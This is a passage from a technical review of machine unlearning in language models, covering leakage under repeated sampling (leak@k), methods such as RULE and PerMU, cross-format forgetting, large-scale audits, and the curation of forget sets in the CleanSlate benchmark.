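Suppose a woman was born in Leeds. When asked for her birthplace, a model generates one sentence naming York with probability 0.30 and five different sentences naming Leeds with probability 0.12 each. The most likely single answer is false, so the model seems to have forgotten her birthplace, but 60% of its sampled answers are correct.

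Rare leaks also add up. If each sample reveals the fact with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ samples is

$$1-(1-s)^k .$$

With a 5% chance per sample, the chance of a leak in 20 samples is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

An average over many questions can hide this risk. *Leak@$k$* gives an example from TOFU, where a model unlearned with NPO revealed the answers to 19% of the forget questions under greedy decoding. With sampling, the average barely changed, at 20.5%, because two changes almost cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked 10.7% of the time, while those that had leaked did so only 62.4% of the time.

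One unlikely token can be enough to start a leak. When researchers asked an unlearned model the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, it gave the correct first digit a probability of only about 0.18. Once it had written most of the price, it gave the correct last digit a probability of 0.86. These figures are averages over two leaking answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

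### Scoring the worst of many answers

The leak@$k$ score measures the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers. Each answer gets a score $S_j$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the true answer it reveals, and

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big].$$

The researchers sampled 200 answers to each question and used all of them to estimate the score for smaller values of $k$. If every answer scores either 0 or 1, and $c$ of the $n$ samples leak, the estimate for one question is

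$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random choice of $k$ samples includes a leak.

They tested Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, Llama 2 7B on the news articles in MUSE, and Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The methods included gradient difference, RMU, NPO and several NPO variants. On TOFU, a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the true one. The table shows these scores for unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, and its last column gives the average score on retained questions. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are newer unlearning methods.

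| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| Partial Model Collapse | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
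| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

After NPO, a single sample revealed the answer about a fifth of the time, and drawing 128 samples revealed it for about three quarters of the questions. The researchers conclude that almost no existing method achieves true forgetting.

The retrained model's score weakens that conclusion. That model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it scored 0.622 with 128 samples, presumably through lucky guesses or mistakes by the judging model, both of which become more likely with more attempts. NPO closed 69% of the gap between the original and retrained models with one sample and 53% with 128. Repeated sampling therefore makes NPO look somewhat worse, but most of the rise in its score also occurs in the retrained model. BLUR-NPO and LoUK scored below the retrained model throughout, so their leaks on TOFU are not good evidence of remaining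 knowledge.

Leakage depended more on top-$p$ than on temperature. Top-$p$ sampling draws only from the nucleus, the group of most likely tokens that *SHRED* also uses, and $p$ sets the total probability of those tokens. At $p=0.2$, the nucleus often contains only one token because that token's probability is above 0.2, so the model behaves almost as it does under greedy decoding. A company could reduce leaks by restricting sampling in this way, but this would not protect a model that others can download and run with their own settings.

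On the news articles, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128. Here too, the retrained model sometimes gave the right answer. In one published example, it correctly answered that Vodafone wanted to cut 11,000 jobs.

The multiple-choice results on WMDP are harder to interpret because a model guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight attempts. A score that rises with more attempts therefore does not prove that knowledge remains. The free-text results are more informative. RMU leaked little when sampling was tightly restricted, but clearly more when it was not. NPO leaked nothing because it produced gibberish.

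### Adding the model's leaks to the forget set

RULE, short for Robust Unlearning under Leak@$k$, updates the forget set with answers that the model still gives after unlearning. On TOFU, it works as follows:

1. Unlearn the original forget set with an ordinary method, such as gradient difference.
2. Sample 20 answers to each forget question and 5 to each retained question from the current model.
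3. Compare each sample with the true answer. Add the forget-question samples that imply it to the forget set, and the correct answers to retained questions to the retain set.
4. Train for five more passes on the enlarged sets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been three rounds.

This is the filtered sampling described earlier, repeated so that it also catches paraphrases that become likely during training.

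With 128 samples, leakage on TOFU was 0.041 for RULE, compared with 0.835 for gradient difference. Partial Model Collapse also leaked little, consistent with its earlier sampling results, but its score on retained questions fell from 0.369 before unlearning to 0.235. RULE's score rose to 0.397, probably because it had trained on additional correct answers to those questions.

However, RULE was tested on the same TOFU questions it had trained on, and the entailment test that selected its training examples also measured its success. For the news articles, the researchers had GPT-4o write the training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test. The gains there were much smaller. RULE started from a BLUR-NPO model and lowered its 128-sample score from 0.79 to 0.68, but the one-sample score rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.15, and the score on retained questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20.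 The new questions may not fully explain the smaller gains, because the model and forget loss also differed from those used on TOFU.

RULE's very low score on TOFU may also be a problem. Training against the right answers could make them suspiciously unlikely, as NPO did in the multiple-choice test by Scholten and colleagues. No one has reported results on that test for RULE.

Three rounds of RULE took about two hours, compared with 10 minutes for the initial unlearning. That is a modest amount of time for 400 questions. The larger requirement is a true answer for every question, which the program needs to identify the samples that leak.

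### Would paraphrases do as well?

Having another language model paraphrase each forget example in several ways might be simpler. UNSTAR, an earlier method, does this for both questions and answers. *Leak@$k$* argues that paraphrasing alone may miss answers the target model is still likely to give, because the paraphrases come from outside that model.

The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it because the comparison does not include UNSTAR or any other forget set enlarged with paraphrases. An outside writer might also think of useful wordings that 20 samples from the target model would miss. If a wording has probability 0.01, it will be absent from all 20 samples 82% of the time.

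Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, try to avoid both sampling and paraphrasing. They consider it impractical to write out every version of a fact, so their method, PerMU, disrupts the model's recognition of the subject by adding random noise to the internal representation of the subject's name in each forget example. The model can still use the question's grammar and context but has trouble recalling facts about that person.

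PerMU then compares two sets of next-token probabilities, one from the original question $x$ and one from the noisy version $x'$, and trains the model towards

$$p(y\mid x')-C\,p(y\mid x).$$

The constant $C$, usually 0.1, controls how strongly training pushes down answers the model gives when it recognizes the name. This training can lower the probability of several likely wordings at once, even though the forget set contains only one of them. A retain loss protects other knowledge.

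Wang and colleagues compared PerMU with 13 other methods on TOFU, Harry Potter questions and ZsRE, a set of short factual questions. These are the average probabilities of the correct answers when Llama 2 7B had to forget 5% of TOFU:

| Method | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| NPO | 84.4% | 61.5% |
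| PerMU | 39.2% | 30.1% |

Wang and colleagues show that PerMU removed more knowledge than the older methods at a similar level of general usefulness. They also conclude that the older methods do not generalize to rephrased questions, but their results don't show that these methods removed knowledge under one wording and left it under another. The researchers had adjusted the learning rates to keep general usefulness similar across methods, and at those rates gradient ascent and NPO left most of the listed knowledge in place, even when the model was asked the original questions.

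A separate test of PerMU on a small Phi model is more informative. Raising $C$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.1% to 13.7% on the original questions and from 22.8% to 12.2% on the rephrased ones. At 0.4, both probabilities were below 1%. Forgetting therefore extended to the rephrased questions, but the model's overall usefulness score fell from 50.1 to 31.9.

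Forgetting was harder to extend to logically related questions. After training a model to forget that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, the researchers might ask who William's father is, ask about Charles by his full name, or ask for the birthday of Charles's son. Gradient ascent left ROUGE scores of 84 on reversed questions, 92 on questions with another name for the subject, and 99 on questions needing another step of reasoning. PerMU scored 77, 88 and 86, while a retrained model scored about 50 on each. Instructing the original model to act as if it did not know the subject scored 65 on the questions with another name, better than any of the training methods.

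### From one question format to another

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tests whether forgetting carries over from one format to another, using facts about famous people that models had learned in ordinary pre-training. For example, a model might no longer answer "When was Stephen King born?" but still complete a sentence with his birth year or choose it from a list.

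Refusal training on question-answer pairs reduced the probability of correct answers by 58% on questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple-choice problems. Gradient ascent on plain text generalized better to the other two formats, reducing the probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple-choice problems.

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal training may teach the model to refuse a particular kind of prompt without changing how it responds to others. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of tokens such as "1947", but in a multiple-choice test the model only has to write "A", which the forget loss never made less likely.

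The percentages exaggerate the gap a little, because even a model that knew nothing would give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. If the original probability was 80%, complete forgetting would reduce it by only 69%. Still, a reduction of 5% means that refusal training had almost no effect on the multiple-choice answers.

With other methods, training on text can carry over to multiple choice. After training on passages, RMU brought accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions close to chance, perhaps because it doesn't target particular answer tokens. Information still leaked in free text after RMU, though, so near-chance accuracy on multiple choice does not guarantee that a model will reveal nothing when it writes freely.

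Ye and colleagues propose Rank-One Concept Redirection, which directly edits the model's parameters so that it represents the subject to be forgotten as a different one, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. They report better forgetting across formats than the usual methods achieve, and the edit takes seconds. But the edited model will make false statements about a real person.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether forgetting transfers between two separate sets of questions about the same claims. The claims come from papers in OLMo's training data, some of which journals later retracted. The questions include multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank, and judging whether a reason supports an assertion. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer in tests of gradient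 difference on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

| Papers | Questions used for unlearning | First set, before and after | Second set, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | First set | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 |
| Computer science | Second set | 94.2 → 78.4 | 89.2 → 83.6 |
| Medicine | First set | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 |
| Medicine | Second set | 78.6 → 68.8 | 66.0 → 32.3 |
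| Retracted | First set | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 |
| Retracted | Second set | 87.9 → 54.9 | 84.6 → 44.1 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays within the questions used for training, which holds when the model trains on the first set but less so when it trains on the second. With the retracted papers, training on the second set lowered the score on the first by 33 percentage points and on the second by 41. With the computer science papers, it lowered the score on the first set more than on the second. Paul and colleagues also found that some question types produced more forgetting than others, which might explain why the result depends on which set the model trains on.

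On a Llama 3 model, forgetting from NPO with a retain loss transferred well to the second question set, but the training seriously damaged the model. On the medical claims, training on the first set lowered the match rate from 71.9% to 26.7% on that set and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the second. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.8% to 47.3%. The match rate on the second set may have fallen partly because the model had become worse at exam-style questions in general.

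### Audits that go beyond the forget set

Testing a model on the exact text in its forget set overstates how much it has forgotten, because training targeted those sentences and may have missed other wordings. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that models unlearned with two kinds of elicited set still stated an invented author's LGBTQ+ identity with small changes in wording.

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) gave early evidence that a high forget loss does not guarantee that a model has stopped giving harmful responses. Gradient ascent raised the prediction loss on harmful examples above 60 after about 200 batches, but the harmful responses stopped only after considerably more training.

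A better audit needs questions that are written separately from the forget set and cover its facts. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces LUCID, a system that writes such questions automatically. LUCID extracts facts from the forget and retain texts as triplets like those in CONFS. It discards any triplet that appears in both, because unlearning should not remove that knowledge. A language model then receives each remaining fact with its source passage and writes roughly four questions about it.

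LUCID produced 69,609 questions for MUSE's news articles and 111,855 for its books, whereas MUSE tests knowledge of each collection with 100 questions. Jiang and colleagues estimate that MUSE's questions cover 0.78% of the extracted news facts and 7.11% of the book facts. They counted a fact as covered if a question mentioned both of its entities, even if the question asked about a different relation, so the true coverage is probably lower.

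LUCID finds over a thousand times as many cases of remembered knowledge as MUSE, but much of that increase comes from asking about 700 times as many questions on the news articles. The percentage drop in cases during unlearning is a more useful comparison. For gradient ascent with a KL retain loss on news, the number of answers that implied the truth fell by 84% on MUSE's questions, from 19 to 3, but by only 8% on LUCID's, from 23,605 to 21,650. A developer relying on MUSE alone would have greatly overestimated how well the method worked.

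LUCID sometimes shows more forgetting than this. With NPO and a prediction-based retain loss on the books, LUCID's count fell by 53%, while the count on MUSE's questions rose from 15 to 34. Small audits can therefore overstate or understate forgetting.

Removing shared facts also matters, because about 32% of the facts extracted from the news forget set also appeared in the retain set. Including them raised the average entailment score of unlearned models from about 0.31–0.34 to 0.41–0.46. The overlap therefore made unlearning look less complete than it was, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as making unlearning look more effective. The overlap may also explain some of the correct answers from MUSE's retrained model, which could have learned the same facts from the retain set.

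Automated audits introduce errors too. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. The written answers were more accurate, at 91% and 84%, because the question writer could also see the source passage. LUCID's results also weren't compared with a retrained model, so some of what looks like remembered knowledge may be guesswork.

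### Withheld answers and stored knowledge

Even a perfect test of a model's answers would not show whether unlearning had erased the knowledge. If none of 200 samples reveals a fact, the chance that any one sample reveals it could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The model might also never state the fact in its answers to the tested questions and still use it in its internal calculations.

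*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model's hidden representations. Wang and colleagues found that after gradient ascent, the first token of the correct answer rose sharply in rank in the model's middle layers. But it still ranked high at the end, so this example partly reflects incomplete suppression.

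Brief further training can also restore suppressed abilities, as it did after Exclusive Unlearning. Low leakage under repeated sampling therefore does not establish removal in *SoK*'s sense.

### A direct comparison of forget sets

A useful experiment would build four forget sets of equal size from the same facts. The first would repeat a single statement of each fact, the second would use paraphrases from an outside writer, the third would contain answers sampled once from the target model, and the fourth would add new leaks after each round, as RULE does. Every run would use the same forget loss and retain set, and researchers would compare models that had lost the same amount of other knowledge.

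The test questions would have to be new to all the models and cover several formats, and researchers would have to sample many answers to each question. A retrained model would show how many correct answers to expect from guessing. Researchers could then give every model the same brief further training, without showing it the forgotten answers, and check whether the unlearned models recovered them more often than the retrained one.

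If paraphrases from outside the model reduced leakage as much as the model's own answers, developers would not need to sample the model repeatedly. If RULE did better on new questions as well as those it trained on, its extra computation would be easier to justify. If every forget set worked on questions but failed on multiple choice, or if the facts returned after brief training, developers would need a different unlearning method more than better wordings.

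## From a deletion request to a forget set

Most of the experiments so far began with a list of facts that researchers already had. A music publisher who wants a model to stop reciting a song can supply the title and lyrics, but not the forum posts, reviews and quotations that may also have taught the model the words. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) use "forget set curation" to mean turning such a request into training text, and "curator" to mean the program that does this. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, tests whether a curator can choose text that makes a model forget the requested song and nothing else.

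### What CleanSlate measures

A deletion request in CleanSlate requires only that a model stop reproducing a work word for word. The model should still be able to answer questions about the work and continue other works as before. The benchmark covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg.

To find out what text a model can reproduce, Jha and colleagues slide a window along each work, ten characters at a time. Each window holds a 100-character prompt and the 100 characters that follow, and it counts as extractable if the model gives the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.001. At that probability, sampling 1,000 continuations gives about a 63% chance of producing the exact text at least once. If 100 characters make about 25 tokens, passing requires an average probability of roughly 0.76 per token, so the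 test picks out text that the model predicts well.

For each of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers sampled 50 works in which at least 5% of the windows were extractable, except for OLMo-3-7B, which had only 38 such works. They treated these as the requested works and used all the others as a comparison. After unlearning, they counted the extractable windows left in each group.

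They test knowledge separately with 12,088 question-answer pairs, including one about where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. They kept a question only if at least one of two outside models could answer it without seeing the text, so that a good score doesn't depend on memorizing the work. Six general tests cover mathematics, reasoning, common sense, reading, programming and predicting the last word of a passage.

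Some extractable text has no source in the training data, so a search of that data could not explain it. "Drive" by The Weeknd came out after Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-32B, but both models assign a high probability to parts of its lyrics because the chorus repeats and the prompt already contains nearly the same words as the continuation.

### How a work spreads through a corpus

Jha and colleagues measure a song's spread by its coverage, the share of its words that belong to an exact match of at least $n$ words somewhere in a corpus. In the text mix used for a late stage of OLMo 3 training, "Never Gonna Give You Up" has a coverage of 94.2% at $n = 5$ and 56.4% at $n = 25$. The matches come from at least 147 documents. A curator that looked only for lyrics pages would miss the copies and fragments in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review that uses the chorus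 to praise a sandwich.

New works can also contain older phrases. "Red Terror", another song by The Weeknd, is newer than the same text mix, but about 20% of it appears there in matches of at least seven words because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Training a model against those lines would also train it against the poem.

Exact matching misses translations and even small punctuation changes, so it understates how far a work has spread. But short matches can be coincidences, and 98.6% of the works have at least one five-word match. Extractable passages often lie where matches are dense, as in a chorus, but Jha and colleagues don't claim that the matching documents caused the model to learn those passages.

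### Searching for the requested text

Two of the curators use BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. One searches part of OLMo 3's pretraining data, and the other searches the later mix. A third curator uses Infini-gram-mini, which finds the longest exact matches in the later mix. All three cut the retrieved passages into 200-character windows and keep at most 128 per work.

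An "evaluation-aware" curator skips the search and uses every window of the requested works as the forget set. Jha and colleagues regard this as a check on the benchmark, because unlearning then trains on the same windows that the test uses. But it could also arise in practice, since a publisher could easily hand over the lyrics.

The table compares this curator with the BM25 search of the pretraining data, with SimNPO as the unlearning method in both cases. The last column gives the average change on the six general tests in percentage points, and the other columns give the percentage fall in the number of extractable windows.

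| Model | Search: requested works | Search: other works | Full text: requested works | Full text: other works | Full text: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.3 | 38.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 | −7.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 43.1 | 30.8 | 100.0 | 97.0 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 | 51.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −10.4 |
| Nemotron-9B | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100.0 | 80.3 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 2.1 | 100.0 | 82.7 | −3.9 |
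| OLMo-3-7B | 1.0 | 2.9 | 100.0 | 72.2 | −0.9 |
| Average | 21.4 | 23.4 | 99.4 | 86.3 | −5.5 |

The search removed an average of 21.4% of the requested windows and 23.4% of the windows nobody had asked to remove. The imbalance is much larger in absolute numbers because the second group includes so many works. Llama lost about 170 extractable windows from the requested works and about 5,700 from the rest. The other two search curators did no better, averaging 20.5% and 21.6% for requested works and about 26% for the rest.

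Searching the wrong corpus may be part of the problem, since OLMo's training data is only a proxy for what the other developers used. But OLMo-3-7B, which was trained on that data, hardly changed either, so having the right corpus was not enough.

A likelier cause is the text in the windows. BM25 retrieves passages of up to 2,000 characters, and the curator takes windows from anywhere in them. A window from the restaurant review may contain no lyrics at all. SimNPO also puts little pressure on text that the model finds hard to predict. With the settings used here, its forget loss for one window comes to

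$$\mathcal{L}=\log\big(1+\bar p^{\,2}\big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the continuation. The derivative with respect to $\log\bar p$ is $2\bar p^{\,2}/(1+\bar p^{\,2})$. That is 0.73 for a barely extractable window, where $\bar p$ is 0.76, but only 0.17 for ordinary prose with a $\bar p$ of 0.3. Most of the retrieved text may simply have had little effect.

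### Training on the requested works themselves

When the forget set contained the full text of the requested works, the models almost completely stopped reciting them. They also lost 72% to 100% of the extractable windows in other works. Llama's score on the reasoning test fell from 64.6% to 27.0%, and Qwen's accuracy on the questions about songs and books fell from 34.7% to 12.8%. The other models lost 1 to 6 points on those questions. Because this accuracy score combines questions about requested and other works, it can't show whether knowledge of the requested ones suffered more.

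Jha and colleagues say other works were damaged because the documents that support one song overlap with those that support many others. This overlap can explain some of the damage, but it seems unlikely to explain why Llama stopped reciting every other song and book in the benchmark after training against 50 works. The model may instead have become less likely to continue any familiar text exactly. A small change of that kind would push weakly memorized passages below the extraction threshold. At an average probability of 0.80 per token, a 25-token continuation has a probability of 0.0038 and counts as extractable, but at 0.75 per token its probability is 0.0008, which is too low to count. Strongly memorized choruses need a much larger change, though, and Llama stopped reciting those too.

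The retain set probably made this worse. Every run used the same 1,646 Wikipedia passages, so the model wasn't trained to continue other songs during unlearning. In Kim and colleagues' TOFU experiments, a retain set of facts about other invented authors prevented most of the damage to such facts. Nobody has tried a retain set of songs that the model should keep in CleanSlate, so the results don't establish that exact targeting must damage other works.

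The evaluation-aware set also contains a lot of text that the model couldn't recite even before unlearning. For Llama, only 599 of the set's 8,513 windows were extractable at that point. Kim and colleagues worried about this mismatch between a forget set and the model's knowledge. The set matches the deletion request exactly, but not what the model had memorized. A set limited to the extractable windows and their neighbours might do less harm.

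How much the loss matters depends on which works the model forgets. A company may be happy if its model stops reciting other copyrighted songs, but it would have more reason to regret losing a poem by Poe. The declines in reasoning and mathematics are clearly harmful.

### Changing the unlearning method

Jha and colleagues then gave the same forget sets to UNDIAL and RMU. UNDIAL trains the model towards the predictions of a frozen copy, after subtracting 10 from the logit of each token in the forget text. This divides the token's odds by about 22,000, so the new target is usually close to zero, whether the token comes from a lyric or a restaurant review. These are averages for Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B:

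| Forget set | Method | Requested works, fall (%) | Other works, fall (%) | General tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| BM25, pretraining data | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| BM25, pretraining data | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| BM25, later mix | SimNPO | 6.8 | 20.1 | −0.6 |
| BM25, later mix | UNDIAL | 92.9 | 86.5 | −5.3 |
| BM25, later mix | RMU | 37.4 | 48.2 | −20.5 |
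| Infini-gram, later mix | SimNPO | 7.9 | 20.6 | −0.4 |
| Infini-gram, later mix | UNDIAL | 84.5 | 79.0 | −2.0 |
| Infini-gram, later mix | RMU | 34.8 | 44.3 | −17.6 |
| Full text | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Full text | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| Full text | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

With the same BM25 forget set, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the requested windows and UNDIAL removed 98.2%. The search had evidently found usable text, though a test with SimNPO alone would have suggested otherwise. Some of the gap may come from the settings rather than the methods. SimNPO made one pass through the forget set and weighted the forget loss an eighth as much as the retain loss, while UNDIAL made two passes and weighted the losses equally.

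The choice of text still mattered. With SimNPO, suppression ranged from almost none to complete, depending on the text. With UNDIAL, every set suppressed most of the requested text, but the sets from the search lowered the general scores by 1.3 to 5.3 points, while the full text did not lower them. RMU also did less general damage with the full text, and suppressed more. These comparisons are the best evidence in CleanSlate that finding the right text reduces side effects. Under UNDIAL, however, using the full text did not protect the other songs, which lost about as much of their extractable text as they did with the search sets.

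The RMU averages combine very different outcomes. With the BM25 set from the pretraining data, Llama lost 97.0% of the requested windows and nearly all its mathematical ability, while the other two models barely changed.

Differences in set size complicate every comparison between curators. For Llama, the search of the pretraining data produced 2,901 windows and the full text produced 8,513. With a fixed number of passes, the larger set gets about three times as many updates. When Jha and colleagues doubled the request to 100 works, suppression on Llama with SimNPO and BM25 on the later mix rose from 16.7% to 38.8%, which fits the idea that the amount of training matters. But the general loss from the full text shrank from 10.4 points to 1.5. A larger request should not do less damage to the model, so the general losses probably vary a good deal from run to run.

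### How much of a forget set a model needs

A developer who already has text on the right subject may need only a small part of it. Pal and colleagues found that small random samples of a forget set could work about as well as the full set. RMU's standard forget set for biosecurity has 600 articles, so a 5% sample has 30. Training on the full set lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 64.7% to 30.5%, and training on 30 articles lowered it to 28.0% on average over five samples. The corresponding MMLU scores were 57.5% and 56.7%.

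The model made 20 passes through the 30 articles and one pass through the 600, so it processed the same number of examples in both cases. The experiment therefore shows that RMU needs little variety in the articles, but it doesn't show whether less training would be enough. Three ways of selecting the articles, including one that chose those the model seemed to have memorized best, worked no better than choosing them at random.

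Repeated keywords can explain only part of this, because a 5% sample contains about 14% of the full set's keywords. The model must also have lost some of its knowledge of terms it never saw during unlearning. Pal and colleagues suspect that the examples are correlated in other ways too, and expect that the effect would be weaker if the examples were independent.

The results on MUSE are less uniform. For the Harry Potter books, RMU cut the score for word-for-word reproduction from 99.6 to 4.0 with a 5% sample of the forget set and to 5.4 with the full set. The sample also preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to retain (54.6 versus 40.3). A model retrained without the books scored 14.3 on reproduction, so both versions suppressed reproduction more than removing the data would have.

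Unlearning only a sample of the news articles could fail to protect privacy. MUSE's privacy score measures whether an outsider can tell that the articles were in the training data, and the ideal score is 0. It was −98.7 before unlearning and −99.6 after NPO on a 10% sample, while the reproduction score fell from 58.3 to 20.5, about the same as for a retrained model. This result might satisfy a publisher, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted to hide the use of the articles.

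The success on the Harry Potter books and the damage in CleanSlate may have the same cause. In both experiments, training against some passages stopped a model from reciting passages outside the forget set. Pal and colleagues count this as success because the remaining passages came from the same books, whereas the other songs that Jha and colleagues count as damaged were not part of the request.

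Unlearning with a small sample can be less durable than unlearning with the full set. Adversarial prompts weakened the forgetting by about the same amount for a 5% sample as for the full set. But when Pal and colleagues trained the models on up to 600 unrelated examples of school mathematics or news, the forgotten knowledge came back, in some cases faster and more fully after unlearning with a sample than with the full set.

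### Later tests of the subset result

The closest follow-up, *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026), also tests a way of finding the text. It starts with a few examples of what a model should forget and searches a mixed dataset for more. It computes the average gradient of the prediction loss on the known examples, then picks a small group of other examples whose combined gradients come close to that average. For the retain set, it removes the part of each gradient that points in the forget direction, clusters the remaining examples and chooses representatives from each cluster.

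The main alternative is RASLIK, from *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026). It ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to the gradient of the unwanted output, then puts the most similar in the forget set and the most opposed in the retain set. Bushipaka and colleagues also tried an ordinary semantic search.

In one test, 200 biosecurity examples were hidden among 20,000 medical ones. Given 20 of the 200, GRACE found 82% of the other 180 with a Llama model, while RASLIK found 62% and the search by meaning found 56%. On Harry Potter text, the search by meaning did slightly better than GRACE (48% against 47%), presumably because the names are so distinctive.

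These differences hardly affected forgetting. With a Qwen model, RASLIK started with 10 Harry Potter examples and found only 14 of the other 90. Yet its forgetting score, averaged over both models and both datasets, was at least 0.96 with each of four unlearning methods, where 1 means complete forgetting. For any one method, the scores for the three ways of choosing text differed by at most 0.012. Bushipaka and colleagues take this as support for the subset result.

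This is weaker support than it looks, because a badly damaged model also forgets. With gradient difference, all three approaches scored 0.99 or more on the same average, while the usefulness of the Llama model ranged from 0.21 with the search by meaning to 0.46 with GRACE. Better selection clearly helped preserve the model, but most of that benefit may come from the retain set. When Bushipaka and colleagues kept GRACE's retain set but used RASLIK's forget set, usefulness fell only from 0.57 to 0.55 on biosecurity and from 0.48 to 0.45 on Harry Potter.

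*UPCORE* (2025) makes a stronger case for choosing the forget examples themselves. It leaves out examples with unusual internal representations, about 10% to 30% of the set. Unlearning the remainder did less damage than unlearning the full set or a random subset of the same size. The gains were modest, up to three points on the paper's combined measure in one set of tests.

Other results suggest that very small forget sets work less well. *RapidUn* (2025) varied the number of forget examples from 10 to 80 in a task where a model should stop responding to certain triggers, and every method improved with more examples. The larger sets may also have led to more training updates, in which case the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from more varied examples or from more training.

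*Making LLMs Truly Forget* keeps every forget set at 236 examples. Replacing some of the material about the target facts with supporting facts, from which a model could infer the targets, improved forgetting with all five unlearning methods. With NPO and a retain loss, the forgetting score rose from 0.716 to 0.883, while the score for nearby knowledge fell from 0.924 to 0.891. So for connected facts, the choice of examples matters even when their number is fixed.

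### Data that retraining does not forget

An older experiment on images shows what happens when the forget set resembles the data that a model keeps. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, looked for the training images that are hardest to unlearn. Let $w_i$ be 1 if image $z_i$ is in the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta_u(w)$ be the model after unlearning that set. They chose a forget set of fixed size by minimizing

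$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(\theta_u(w);z_i\big)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and the last term keeps the search stable. A low value means that the unlearned model still classifies the forgotten images correctly.

Researchers removed 10% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and retrained a model from scratch. The new model misclassified 5.3% of the removed images when they were chosen at random, but none when they were the worst-case images. Its accuracy on new images was also slightly higher in the worst-case experiment (94.7% versus 94.4%). The model could learn almost everything in the worst-case images from the remaining ones.

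Some approximate methods assign new labels to the forget images, and these appeared to succeed where retraining had not. After random relabelling, a test for membership in the training data classified 97% of the worst-case images as unseen, compared with 0% for the retrained model. Random relabelling had changed the model's behaviour far more than removing the images would have.

A widely quoted song could behave like these images. If a company deleted the official lyrics page and retrained its model, the model might still learn the chorus from the pages that quote it. By the standard of Yoon and colleagues, the company would have completely removed that page's influence, even though the publisher could still extract the chorus from the model.

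### Why a sample can cover a subject and miss a person

The first-order estimate used by Kim and colleagues suggests when a sample will be enough. Suppose the gradient of the prediction loss on forget example $i$ is $g_i=c+e_i$, where $c$ is common to all the examples and $e_i$ is peculiar to one, with the peculiar parts unrelated to $c$ and to each other. A step of gradient ascent on $m$ examples raises the loss on an example outside the sample by about

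$$\eta\lVert c\rVert^2,$$

whatever $m$ is. For an example in the sample, the rise is about $\eta\big(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert e_i\rVert^2/m\big)$. If the common part is large, a few examples will do nearly as well as hundreds. If the peculiar parts dominate, forgetting stays mostly within the list.

Articles on biosecurity plausibly share much of their content, while private facts about one person share little. That would explain why Pal and colleagues could drop 95% of the articles, while facts omitted from a privacy request largely survived in Kim and colleagues' experiment. WMDP also tests the subject as a whole, using questions separate from the articles, so even unlearning with the full set succeeds only if forgetting spreads beyond the articles.

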